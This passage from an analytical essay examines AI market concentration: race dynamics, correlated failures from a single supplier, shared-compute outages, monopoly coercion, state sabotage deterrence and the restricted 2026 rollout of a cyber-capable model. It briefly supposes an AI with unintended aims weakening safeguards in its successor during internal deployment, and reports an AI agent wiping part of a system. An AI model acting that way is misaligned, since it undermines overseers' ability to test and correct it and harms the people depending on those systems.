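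A company with no current rivals can still be in a race, and the pressure is stronger the faster others can imitate it. Armstrong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when all the teams know each other's skill. In their model, the leader's safety level is then its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3, and the leader is completely safe only if its lead is 1 or more.

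In Tsoy's model, by contrast, the threat of entry lowers fees without reducing safety, because safety work costs money but doesn't delay anything. The threat of entry should therefore weaken precautions that delay a release, such as long testing, more than safety work that a company can do while it is still building the AI model.

Reliable information about rivals could reduce the pressure to race. Tan argues that a leader able to verify that nobody else can release AGI soon would stop racing and judge the release on its merits. In the earlier example, it would wait until the AI was worth 37.5 instead of 12.5, though the planner would wait for 62.5. But monitoring can have the opposite effect near the end of the race, because a developer close behind may release an unsafe system first if it learns that its rival is about to win.

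## Depending on a single supplier

In the three-way comparison of safety spending, a monopolist took much less risk than companies racing each other. But when a monopolist fails, all its customers fail at the same time. Such correlated failures can do more harm than the same number spread out over time. For example, shoppers can pay with another bank's card when one bank's systems go down, but not when every bank's systems go down on the same day.

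Suppose ten sectors of the economy, such as banking, hospitals and electricity, each rely on an AI supplier with a 1% chance of failing in any year. An average of 0.1 sectors fail each year, whether they have ten independent suppliers or share one. Suppose also that damage grows with the square of the number of sectors that fail in the same year. One failure costs $1 billion, two cost $4 billion and ten cost $100 billion. If k independent suppliers each serve an equal number of sectors, the expected damage in billions of dollars is

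0.99/k + 0.01

| Independent suppliers | Chance that any sector fails | Chance that all ten fail | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | $1 billion |
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% | $505 million |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion | $208 million |
| 10 | 9.6% | Almost zero | $109 million |

If ten suppliers each have a 1% chance of failing, a single supplier would have to cut its chance of failing to 0.109%, about a ninth of theirs, to do as little damage as the ten.

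That factor of nine depends on the assumption that damage grows with the square of the number of victims. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) cites data on real security incidents, where the median cost was $77,200 when one organisation was affected and $999,500 when several were. The larger incidents cost 13 times as much and affected about nine organisations, the one where the incident began and about eight others. If damage grew at that rate, the single supplier would need to be only about 1.45 times as reliable. But these were ordinary breaches, and damage may grow faster when whole sectors stop working.

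### Why customers stay

Suppose the sectors that fail share the damage equally. A sector that leaves the shared supplier for an equally reliable independent one cuts the total expected damage by $178 million a year, but half the benefit goes to the other nine sectors. So it will stay if moving costs more than $89 million a year, even though society would gain from any move costing less than $178 million a year. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a similar result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker while its correlated mistakes leave society worse off.

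The supplier can also make leaving more expensive, for example by storing a customer's records in a form that other companies' AI can't use. This lock-in is profitable because each extra dollar it costs to leave is another dollar the supplier can charge before the customer goes. A supplier that ignores the damage its customers' dependence does to other people therefore has a reason to create lock-in, even if it gains nothing from the danger itself.

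### The argument about Windows

*CyberInsecurity*, a 2003 paper by Geer, Pfleeger and five other security experts, made this case against Microsoft. It cites an estimate that Windows had more than 97% of its market. This created a software monoculture, in which most computers run the same software and have the same flaws. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, could spread quickly because the next computer probably had the same flaws. A backup computer protects against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that works on both computers.

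The report calls lock-in "the natural strategy for a monopoly". Microsoft tied its applications closely to Windows, and people who wanted to exchange documents with Office users needed Office too. The report argues that these ties also made the software more complicated, which created more flaws and made repairs more likely to introduce new ones. It warns that Microsoft could use security to justify further lock-in, for example by releasing an email program that would not work with other companies' servers and saying that this kept out viruses.

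The report argues that splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company would only create two monopolies. It instead recommends making Microsoft publish the technical details that competitors need to make compatible products, and offer Office on other systems. It also proposes that no operating system run on more than half the computers in a government or critical industry, and says this would remove the risk from monoculture. In the ten-sector example, two equal suppliers would halve the expected damage, but it would still be more than four times as high as with ten suppliers.

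### The cost of diversity

Dave Aucsmith replied in *Monoculture* (2003), a published exchange with Geer, that companies standardise their computers because buying, running and maintaining several kinds costs more. They would also have to write their own applications for each kind. Aucsmith points out that an airline doesn't buy as many types of aircraft as possible to prevent one design fault from grounding its whole fleet. Computers can share a standard system and still have different firewalls and antivirus programs.

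The comparison works better for one airline than for a whole country. If one airline grounds its fleet, passengers can fly with another, unless every airline uses the same aircraft. But Aucsmith's point about varied defences is harder to dismiss. In a companion article, *Monocultures are hard to find in practice* (2003), Aucsmith also questions whether networks run "essentially the same software", since the software has many versions and configurations.

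Schneier later accepted much of this in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He notes that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because computers had different defences. He adds that experts can protect one system better than less expert staff can protect two, and that "two is little better than one" when diversity in nature comes from hundreds of varieties.

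A second supplier helps most when it can take over from the first. In the example, a sector that can run on either of two suppliers loses service only when both fail, in 0.01% of years. A sector that needs both loses service in 2% of years, twice as often as with a single supplier. The 0.01% figure is reliable only for accidental failures. Cowan (2003), in a post to the security mailing list Bugtraq, argues that an intelligent attacker can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one.

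Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, raised another objection in a 2004 debate with Geer reported by eWeek. The Slammer worm infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the computers on the internet, yet its traffic measurably slowed the network. Charney concluded that the world would need millions of operating systems, not two, to prevent such a slowdown. The slowdown also suggests that a software monoculture can harm people who don't use the software.

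### What happened after 2003

Microsoft became much better at security, as the security research firm Securosis noted in a 2010 look back at the debate. That improvement weakened the original warning, which had relied partly on Microsoft's poor record.

In May 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through unpatched Windows computers in over a hundred countries in one weekend, infecting about 200,000 devices and badly disrupting Britain's National Health Service. A researcher stopped it by accident when he registered a web address that turned out to be its off switch. Both sides of the debate over relying on a single supplier could cite the attack, because one flaw caused harm around the world but reached only a small fraction of Windows computers.

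Other failures came from shared services and components. A 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic to the right addresses, disrupted 69 internet companies, including Netflix, Spotify and Twitter, according to Geer, Jardine and Leverett. After the discovery of the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, Slashdot reported, Geer wrote that the worry had moved from Windows to widely reused components such as OpenSSL, free software that encrypts web traffic. No company had a monopoly on OpenSSL. Breaking up a dominant supplier therefore won't make failures independent if its successors all use the same components.

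### Better defences and more attacks

A large supplier can still argue that it offers better protection. It can spread the cost of good engineers over many customers, learn from attacks on all of them and repair a flaw for everyone at once. Geer, Jardine and Leverett accept that antivirus companies and email providers benefit from their size in this way.

They also point out that a large supplier attracts more attacks. Suppose a small organisation stops 75% of attacks and a large supplier stops 99.9%. If the small organisation would be attacked once a year on its own, it is safer with the supplier only if the supplier is attacked no more than 287 times a year. If it would be attacked twice a year, the limit is 575. Both limits assume that one successful attack on the supplier reaches every customer, which the supplier could prevent by keeping customers' systems separate.

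Large organisations can also be slower to repair their own systems. In a sample of 300 organisations, those with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 47 days longer than those with 500 or fewer to fix half of the flaws that attackers weren't yet using. However, this evidence concerns size rather than market share. An AI company that runs its model on its own computers can also update it for every customer without waiting for them to install anything, but a faulty update would reach them all just as quickly.

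In *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, Sarah Myers West disputes the idea that a few rich companies will provide enough security. She accepts that the idea had a sensible basis, since security is expensive and companies such as Google and Apple could pay for it. But they paid mainly for security that helped sell their products. After the Heartbleed bug was found in OpenSSL, technology companies put money into maintaining the software, but Myers West says the funding came during crises and was never sustained.

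Myers West argues that AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, make this worse. An agent is more useful if it can read private data and act without asking, but this also lets it do more damage when it goes wrong. A company that needs income from agents to recoup its huge investments therefore has a reason to ask for more access than is safe. Myers West also blames an outage at Amazon's cloud business on an AI agent that wiped part of a system after Amazon had pushed its staff to use agents.

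Her argument is a good reply to the claim that a big budget guarantees good security. It is a weaker argument against monopoly, because several competing companies selling agents would have the same reason to demand access, and might have less time to make the agents safe. The safety testing she calls for, done by people independent of the AI companies, would be useful with one company or several.

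### Rival models that make the same mistakes

The benefit of having several suppliers also depends on how differently their AI models fail. If ten sectors each use a different security tool but all the tools miss the same flaw, every sector is open to the same attack.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company tended to make more of the same mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Customers who all choose the best available models may therefore get less diversity than they expect.

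Rival models did provide some diversity. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used AI to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. If they all used the same model and job description, 75% of applicants would get no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each employer chose applicants independently at random. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20% got none. Some of the agreement between models may be justified, because some applicants suit the job less well.

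*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It suggests that shared training data and similar training methods and designs may be responsible. But a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they work independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that how much monoculture researchers find depends on what they think independence would look like and on which models and questions they include.

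Even moderate correlation matters in the ten-sector example. If the failures of any two suppliers have a correlation of ρ, the expected damage with ten suppliers, in billions of dollars, is

0.109 + 0.891ρ

With a correlation of 0.3, a single supplier would need to be only 2.7 times as reliable as each of the ten to match them, and with 0.5, only 1.8 times. The correlation between forecasting errors can't be used directly in this formula, because a wrong answer from a model doesn't necessarily stop a sector working.

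### Outages and shared computers

Competing AI companies can also depend on the same computers. In 2026 SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, rented its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Google also agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX. The Chinese outlet Ifeng Tech (2026) reported that Elon Musk has said SpaceX could end Anthropic's deal early, with enough notice, if computing power became very scarce. Anthropic's customers therefore depend partly on one of its competitors, even though they may never have dealt with that company.

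ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. Claude's problems began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's seven minutes later, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that SpaceX's AI division confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem without naming a supplier. The Memphis outage could explain both Claude's and Grok's failures, but neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has confirmed this. OpenAI blamed a routing error for a 34-minute disruption that began while Claude was still having problems.

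Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the two services' reported availability over 90 days as 99.64% and 99.4%, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for less than three minutes in 90 days, and it would take about three years to accumulate the 34 minutes of overlap seen here. This doesn't prove a common cause, since the outages were partial and services may be more likely to fail at busy times of day.

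The cause of the outages made little difference to customers that morning. Ticong (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching models doesn't help much when several services fail at once. Switching can help when only one service fails, as when Claude had a partial outage on 29 September, if the customer has already made its systems work with another model and the other supplier has spare capacity.

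A supplier's safeguards can also block a particular job while its service is running normally, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its break-in. A second supplier then helps only if its safeguards allow the work, or if the customer can run its model on their own machines.

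## When the holder turns its lead against others

A supplier that cuts off its customers by accident usually wants to restore service quickly, but the only company with a powerful AI could cut off its customers on purpose or never sell them its best model. It could also use its lead to take over other markets, pressure governments, or demand payment for not arming someone's rivals.

### Keeping the best model

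A company can't use the computing power it sells for its own research. One researcher quoted in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. If customers would pay only $200,000 for that computing, the company would do better to keep it for its own research.

The company may still sell some of its computing power. Suppose it has 100 units. The first unit it uses for research is worth $10 million, and each further unit is worth $0.1 million less than the one before. Customers would pay $3 million per unit, but each sale also costs the company $1 million in future profits by helping competitors catch up. A sale is therefore worth $2 million to the company, so it keeps about 80 units and sells 20. If a better model doubled the value of computing in research, it would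 keep about 90.

The interviews collected forecasts from a small group of 25 researchers. Of the 20 with a clear view, half expected a company whose model greatly sped up AI research to keep it for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. The most common reasons for keeping such a model were to avoid helping competitors and to save scarce computing power. Ten researchers mentioned money as a reason to release it. A startup founder said that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, which means showing investors growing revenue.

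A monopoly makes it easier to keep a model private. A company with close rivals loses customers if it withholds something its rivals sell, while a monopoly holder doesn't. The holder can also sell a weaker version and keep the best one for itself. If its private model let it improve its AI by 10% a month while everyone else managed 5%, it would be about three times as far ahead after two years. Many of the researchers doubted that progress could keep compounding like this, often because of limits on computing power.

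*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company's exclusive use of a model can be temporary or permanent. A few months of private testing may be sensible. But according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system to outsiders, and governments can see little of what happens before then.

This secrecy is dangerous in two ways if the company uses its AI to build the next one. An AI with aims its developers didn't intend could weaken the safeguards in its successor before any outsider had tested either system. An obedient AI could give a few people inside the company far more power than anyone outside realised.

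### When the AI does what its owner wants

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, consider an AI that can do most intellectual work and behaves exactly as its creators and providers intend. Its owner could use it for any purpose, including one that harms everyone else. They point to tobacco companies and drug makers accused of putting profit before their customers' health. Society has some power to limit such conduct, but they find it "inconceivable" that this balance of power would survive if only one company or government had such an AI.

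They propose open release, so that regulators could use the same AI to check companies and consumers could use it to protect themselves. Their diagnosis could be right even if open release would be unsafe.

They don't explain in detail how the checks would fail, though. A court can imprison a company's directors without having an AI as good as the company's, but it needs to know what the directors did. Eiras and colleagues rightly say that oversight would be hardest if the company never announced the system. The argument doesn't depend on the owner seeking profit, since an owner with political aims, or a government that seized the AI, would escape the same checks.

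### From market power to coercion

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how a company could get that far. Governments that want economic growth and fear falling behind China exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy, privacy and copyright. They also help finance the companies, protect them from spies and limit competition. With cheap capital and light regulation, the companies then buy up energy suppliers, chipmakers and businesses that use AI. Carvalho calls this an "AI black hole".

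Businesses that remain independent face what economists call a hold-up problem. Suppose an accounting firm replaces staff who cost $10 million a year with AI that costs $4 million. Once the staff have gone, rebuilding the team would cost $5 million on top of salaries. If no other AI is good enough, the supplier can charge almost $15 million for the next year. A long contract signed before the staff left would protect the firm, but only if the firm could prove that the supplier was still providing the promised quality.

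In Carvalho's account, this market power becomes political power. An AI company could threaten to withdraw its service from a country, which would have the effect of a national strike, or secretly give a critic a worse version of it. As workers lost their jobs and stopped paying income tax, governments would come to depend on AI companies for revenue, and the companies could influence public spending.

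The threats work only while customers have no adequate substitute. Carvalho accepted that the threats would lose their force if human-level AI became cheap to build and run, and thought this more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Some danger would remain, because companies that build popular services on cheap models could still dominate their markets.

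Carvalho's second argument applies even without a monopoly. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites shared wealth and power partly because they needed workers and feared revolt. If AI and robots could replace workers and suppress dissent, elites would have less reason to support public education or democracy. Breaking up a dominant company wouldn't restore that mutual dependence.

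Carvalho presents all this as an unlikely worst case. Several steps towards monopoly need a government's consent, and a long chain of events can be improbable even when each step is plausible. A chain of five steps, each with an even chance of following from the one before, would have about a 3% chance of happening in full.

### Keeping a system close to breakdown

The vaccine seller in the earlier example stopped short of ending a threat. Hirota (2025), in *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*, asks when someone would go further and spend resources to keep a system fragile.

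Two players face a dilemma like the one between OrionAI and NovaMind. Each gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. A player who alone refuses to cooperate gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. The players also care about each other, and w is the weight each gives to the other's payoff compared with its own. Cooperation and its absence can each sustain themselves when

(T − R)/(R − S) ≤ w ≤ (P − S)/(T − P)

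where R is the payoff when both cooperate, P when neither does, T for refusing alone and S for cooperating alone. With these numbers, w must lie between 1/4 and 2/3. In this fragile band, each player cooperates only if it expects the other to do so, and a loss of trust can end the arrangement.

An outsider, Hirota's "rational adversary", gains whatever the players lose when cooperation collapses. That is 4 today, but it would be 5 if their cooperation became more productive, so the outsider may prefer to wait. If it does nothing, the players come to trust each other more, and the cost of causing a collapse rises from 0.2 to 0.4. It can prevent this by paying 0.1 per period to keep them in the fragile band. It values a payoff in the next period at 95% of the same payoff today. Hirota's formulas then give these values for its three options:

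| Chance per period that the stakes grow | Cause a collapse now | Wait for growth without interfering | Pay for fragility until growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.80 | 3.01 | 2.46 |
| 33% | 3.80 | 3.97 | 3.87 |
| 75% | 3.80 | 4.30 | 4.35 |

The outsider does best by paying to keep the players fragile only if waiting is better than causing an immediate collapse and the expected saving on a later collapse exceeds the cost of maintenance. In this example, the chance of growth has to be above about 53%. At 75%, the outsider pays for 1.3 periods on average and then causes the collapse. With other numbers, it waits 100 periods on average but still eventually causes a collapse. If the players would stay in the fragile band anyway, the outsider has no reason to pay.

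An AI company normally wants revenue and doesn't benefit from other people's losses as such. Hirota discusses a closer case, a social media platform that earns money from arguments between its users and pays for enough moderation to stop them leaving. The platform may act just as the adversary would while waiting, but for quite different reasons. Hirota therefore warns against inferring a motive from lasting fragility, and describes the adversary as an ideal type rather than a description of any real organisation. Showing that a company was deliberately keeping society fragile would require evidence of what it did and of what would have happened without its interference.

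A collapse would end a company's income. Suppose an AI company earns $10 million a year from anxious customers and spends $3 million keeping them exposed, for a profit of $7 million. If its customers were secure, its profit would be $4 million a year indefinitely. Suppose it also values next year's money at 95% of this year's. The company then does better by making its customers secure if their exposure has more than about a 4% chance each year of causing a collapse. But if it expected its monopoly to end after a year anyway, it would choose the $7 million no matter how great the later risk.

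### What could stop the company

A company that needs customers has good reason not to ruin them. One researcher at a leading AI company said that such companies have "vast incentives" to trade with everyone else, because they know so little about other fields. This is a strong reason to doubt that a company would deliberately ruin others, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would exploit them, since it could take a large share of a healthy economy. The argument is also weaker if AI and robots can supply what the company now buys from other people.

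Staff can refuse orders, resign or tell the public. A company that needs a thousand engineers to carry out a harmful plan has to persuade or deceive most of them, but if AI does the engineering, a few people may be enough. Carvalho's argument about elites and workers applies inside the company too. An AI trained to refuse illegal orders could replace some of the protection that staff provide, as long as the people giving the orders couldn't retrain it.

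The company's own government has the most power over it. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, seven researchers raised the possibility of government intervention, and one predicted that "the FBI would raid them". A government can cut off a data centre's electricity or arrest a company's directors, and having a better model doesn't immediately prevent either. But the government has to know what is happening and be willing to act, and it is less likely to be willing if it relies on the company for defence or tax revenue. If the government seizes the AI, it becomes the monopoly holder.

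Better information would help with the first problem. Five of the researchers preferred transparency to fixed limits on what AI may do. Common proposals included making companies report how far they had automated their own research, and giving outsiders more information about how the companies used their AI internally. A government could require such reports without deciding in advance which capabilities are too dangerous.

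### Sabotage by other states

Foreign governments may be unable to regulate the company, but they could attack it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states would not permit a strategic monopoly on AI. They write that a rival could steal a model or secretly sabotage its training. If that failed, it could attack data centres and eventually threaten targets unrelated to AI. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

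If rival states would sabotage a project to prevent an AI monopoly, a government has a strong reason to restrain a company whose lead alarms other countries. But the threat of sabotage deters only if it is believable and the rivals can recognise a bid for dominance. Suppose a state expects 100 units of harm from a foreign monopoly and 20 from attempting sabotage, including the risk of retaliation. If sabotage succeeds 60% of the time, it is worthwhile when the state thinks the project has more than a one in three chance of producing a monopoly. A state that can't see inside a project might misjudge that chance, and so attack a harmless project or leave a dangerous one alone.

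AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, while this scheme relies on striking first. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a nuclear attack is a clear line to respond to, whereas AI progress has no such line that everyone recognises. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says the scheme also assumes that rivals can detect progress early enough for sabotage to prevent AI that is smarter than people.

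According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), AI projects would need enough security to keep their models from criminals and terrorists, but not so much that rival states couldn't watch and sabotage the projects. A company that protected its model very well would therefore make the threat of sabotage a weaker deterrent.

Sabotage could also start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that it could lead to nuclear escalation, although an unrestrained AI race would raise that risk too, and doesn't determine which is worse. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopted the scheme, so it is better to make those threats stable. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats their original argument as an example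 of hype about military AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes that states have usually carried out sabotage in wartime, so they may be less inclined to sabotage rivals than Hendrycks and Khoja suppose.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes ways to limit the damage from attacks meant to stop a monopoly. States could prefer cyberattacks to bombs, build large data centres far from cities and be open about which ones only serve consumers. These measures would work less well if a company trained its most advanced models on the same computers that served its customers. An attack on those computers could cut off the hospitals and banks that depended on them.

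## How long one firm stays alone, and what happened in 2026

A foreign state has much less reason to sabotage an AI company if the company's lead will disappear within months. Customers can also resist a supplier's demands once someone else sells an adequate substitute. The case against monopoly therefore depends on how long one company can go without a close competitor.

### Why AI might tend towards monopoly

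Training a leading AI model is expensive, but answering one more question with it is cheap. Suppose training costs $1 billion and running the model for everyone who wants it costs $5 billion. One company could serve the whole market for $6 billion, while two would spend $7 billion in total, because each has to train its own model. Economists call this a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several.

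The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI is such a market. They add that a popular product collects more data from its users, which improves the product and attracts more users. A leader may also pull further ahead by using its AI for research. The cost of staying at the frontier also keeps rising. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a $100 million run would be followed three years later by one costing more than $4 billion.

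Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train and ChatGPT perhaps $5 billion to run, against more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025. On those rough figures, eight companies could split the customers equally and still break even if prices stayed the same. But if competition halved total revenue, only one company could cover its costs. So their argument is weaker if competing companies cut prices sharply and demand doesn't grow to compensate.

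Goldstein and Salib's reply about data is stronger. AI companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Success depends more on engineers who can design good problems than on having the most users. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could matter again if AI has to learn jobs such as an electrician's by watching people work. They also note that customers may pay for two models with different strengths, and that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, before OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

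Goldstein and Salib set aside the markets for chips and cloud computing, which they consider more concentrated. They recommend leaving the market for AI models alone for now, because a little market power rewards innovation and competition from imitators soon erodes the profits. But they judge the market by price, quality and innovation. Someone who worries that companies in a race will cut corners on safety could accept all their evidence and still find the speed of innovation alarming.

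### What happens when imitation gets cheaper

Goldstein and Salib's best evidence against a lasting monopoly is the speed of imitation. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, not counting earlier research. V3 far outperformed GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million.

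Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, examines how falling costs affect a government trying to keep a dangerous capability from people it doesn't trust. In this framework, each potential user compares the capability's value with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more of them decide it is worth having, but the number the government will tolerate stays the same. The government has to restrain everyone beyond that number, and may eventually be unable to keep up.

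Suppose that copying a capability costs $1 billion at first and that five untrusted groups would pay that much. Suppose also that the cost halves every eight months, and that each halving doubles the number of groups willing to pay. There would be ten groups after eight months, 20 after 16 months and 40 after two years. If the government can watch only 40, it would lose control soon after that. An export control that doubled the cost of copying would delay this by eight months, as would doubling the number of groups the government could watch.

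Sytsma likewise concludes that export controls and rules on access to cloud computing delay a capability's spread but may not contain it permanently. Governments can extend the delay by investing in enforcement whose cost rises little as the number of groups grows. They should use the time to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the AI becomes common.

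So the process that frees customers from a monopoly holder also arms criminals, at about the same time. It may not free every customer. The policy writer Anton Leicht points out that last year's capability gets cheaper while the newest keeps getting more expensive. A hospital that wants AI to summarise its records only needs a model that is good enough, and imitators will soon sell it one. A bank defending itself against criminals who use the latest AI may need a model at least as good as theirs. If one company always has the best model, the bank could depend on that company indefinitely, even though competitors imitate each model within months.

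### The lag behind the leaders

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, came out in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older.

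AISI found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Attackers who wait also save money, since a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the older closed models and $46 with GLM-5.2. But the closed models in this comparison came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results don't predict how quickly open models will match those jumps.

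In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the next version of GLM, and reported that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly ahead of the 83.8% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. If those tests reflect real work, GLM-5.3 was an adequate substitute for Mythos 5 for defenders looking for flaws, but a weaker one for anyone who needed a working attack.

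A lead in building attacks is also much narrower than a monopoly on AI. Lawfare reported that on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Developers who use OpenRouter are probably more willing to switch than most customers, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a monopoly on AI in general.

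### The launch of Mythos Preview

Anthropic had this narrow kind of lead in April 2026. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited access to the members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. The company also gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations.

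Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human help. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ability to build complete attacks was a main reason Anthropic limited the release.

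Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls the launch "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Mozilla's experience suggests that it does at least find them better than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, though it may also have searched harder the second time.

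The evidence on attacks is better, because AISI tested several models itself. Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. However, it could not reliably break into well-defended networks, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Schneier could be right that other tools find many of the same flaws, and Anthropic could still have been right to worry about what the model did with them.

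### How soon others caught up

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already come out in the same month as Mythos Preview, and AISI put the two models' advances in the same class. By early June, OpenAI was also vetting security researchers and organisations before giving them its more capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

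Open-weight models took longer. In late September, five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on Anthropic's behalf in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to it "have now arrived". Anthropic has an interest in emphasising the danger of a competitor with weaker safeguards, but it was also in effect admitting that an open-weight competitor had caught up less than four months after the June prediction.

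The table sets Anthropic's access rules beside what its competitors had.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Anthropic's restricted models | What competitors had |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 organisations | GPT-5.5 |
| June | About 200 organisations | GPT-5.5-Cyber, for vetted users |
| August | Business customers could also order scans of their own code | GLM-5.3 announced, with weights to follow after two weeks |
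| October | Security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access | GLM-5.3's weights public |

A second supplier did little to help small companies that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had approved, since both firms chose their users. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complained that attackers could already secretly run an open model nearly as capable as Mythos, while defenders still couldn't use Mythos.

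### Who got in

In the two months after the launch, organisations lobbied Anthropic for access. On 2 June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) mentions a report that these included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

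Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 100,000 needed them, the programme had reached 0.2% of that number.

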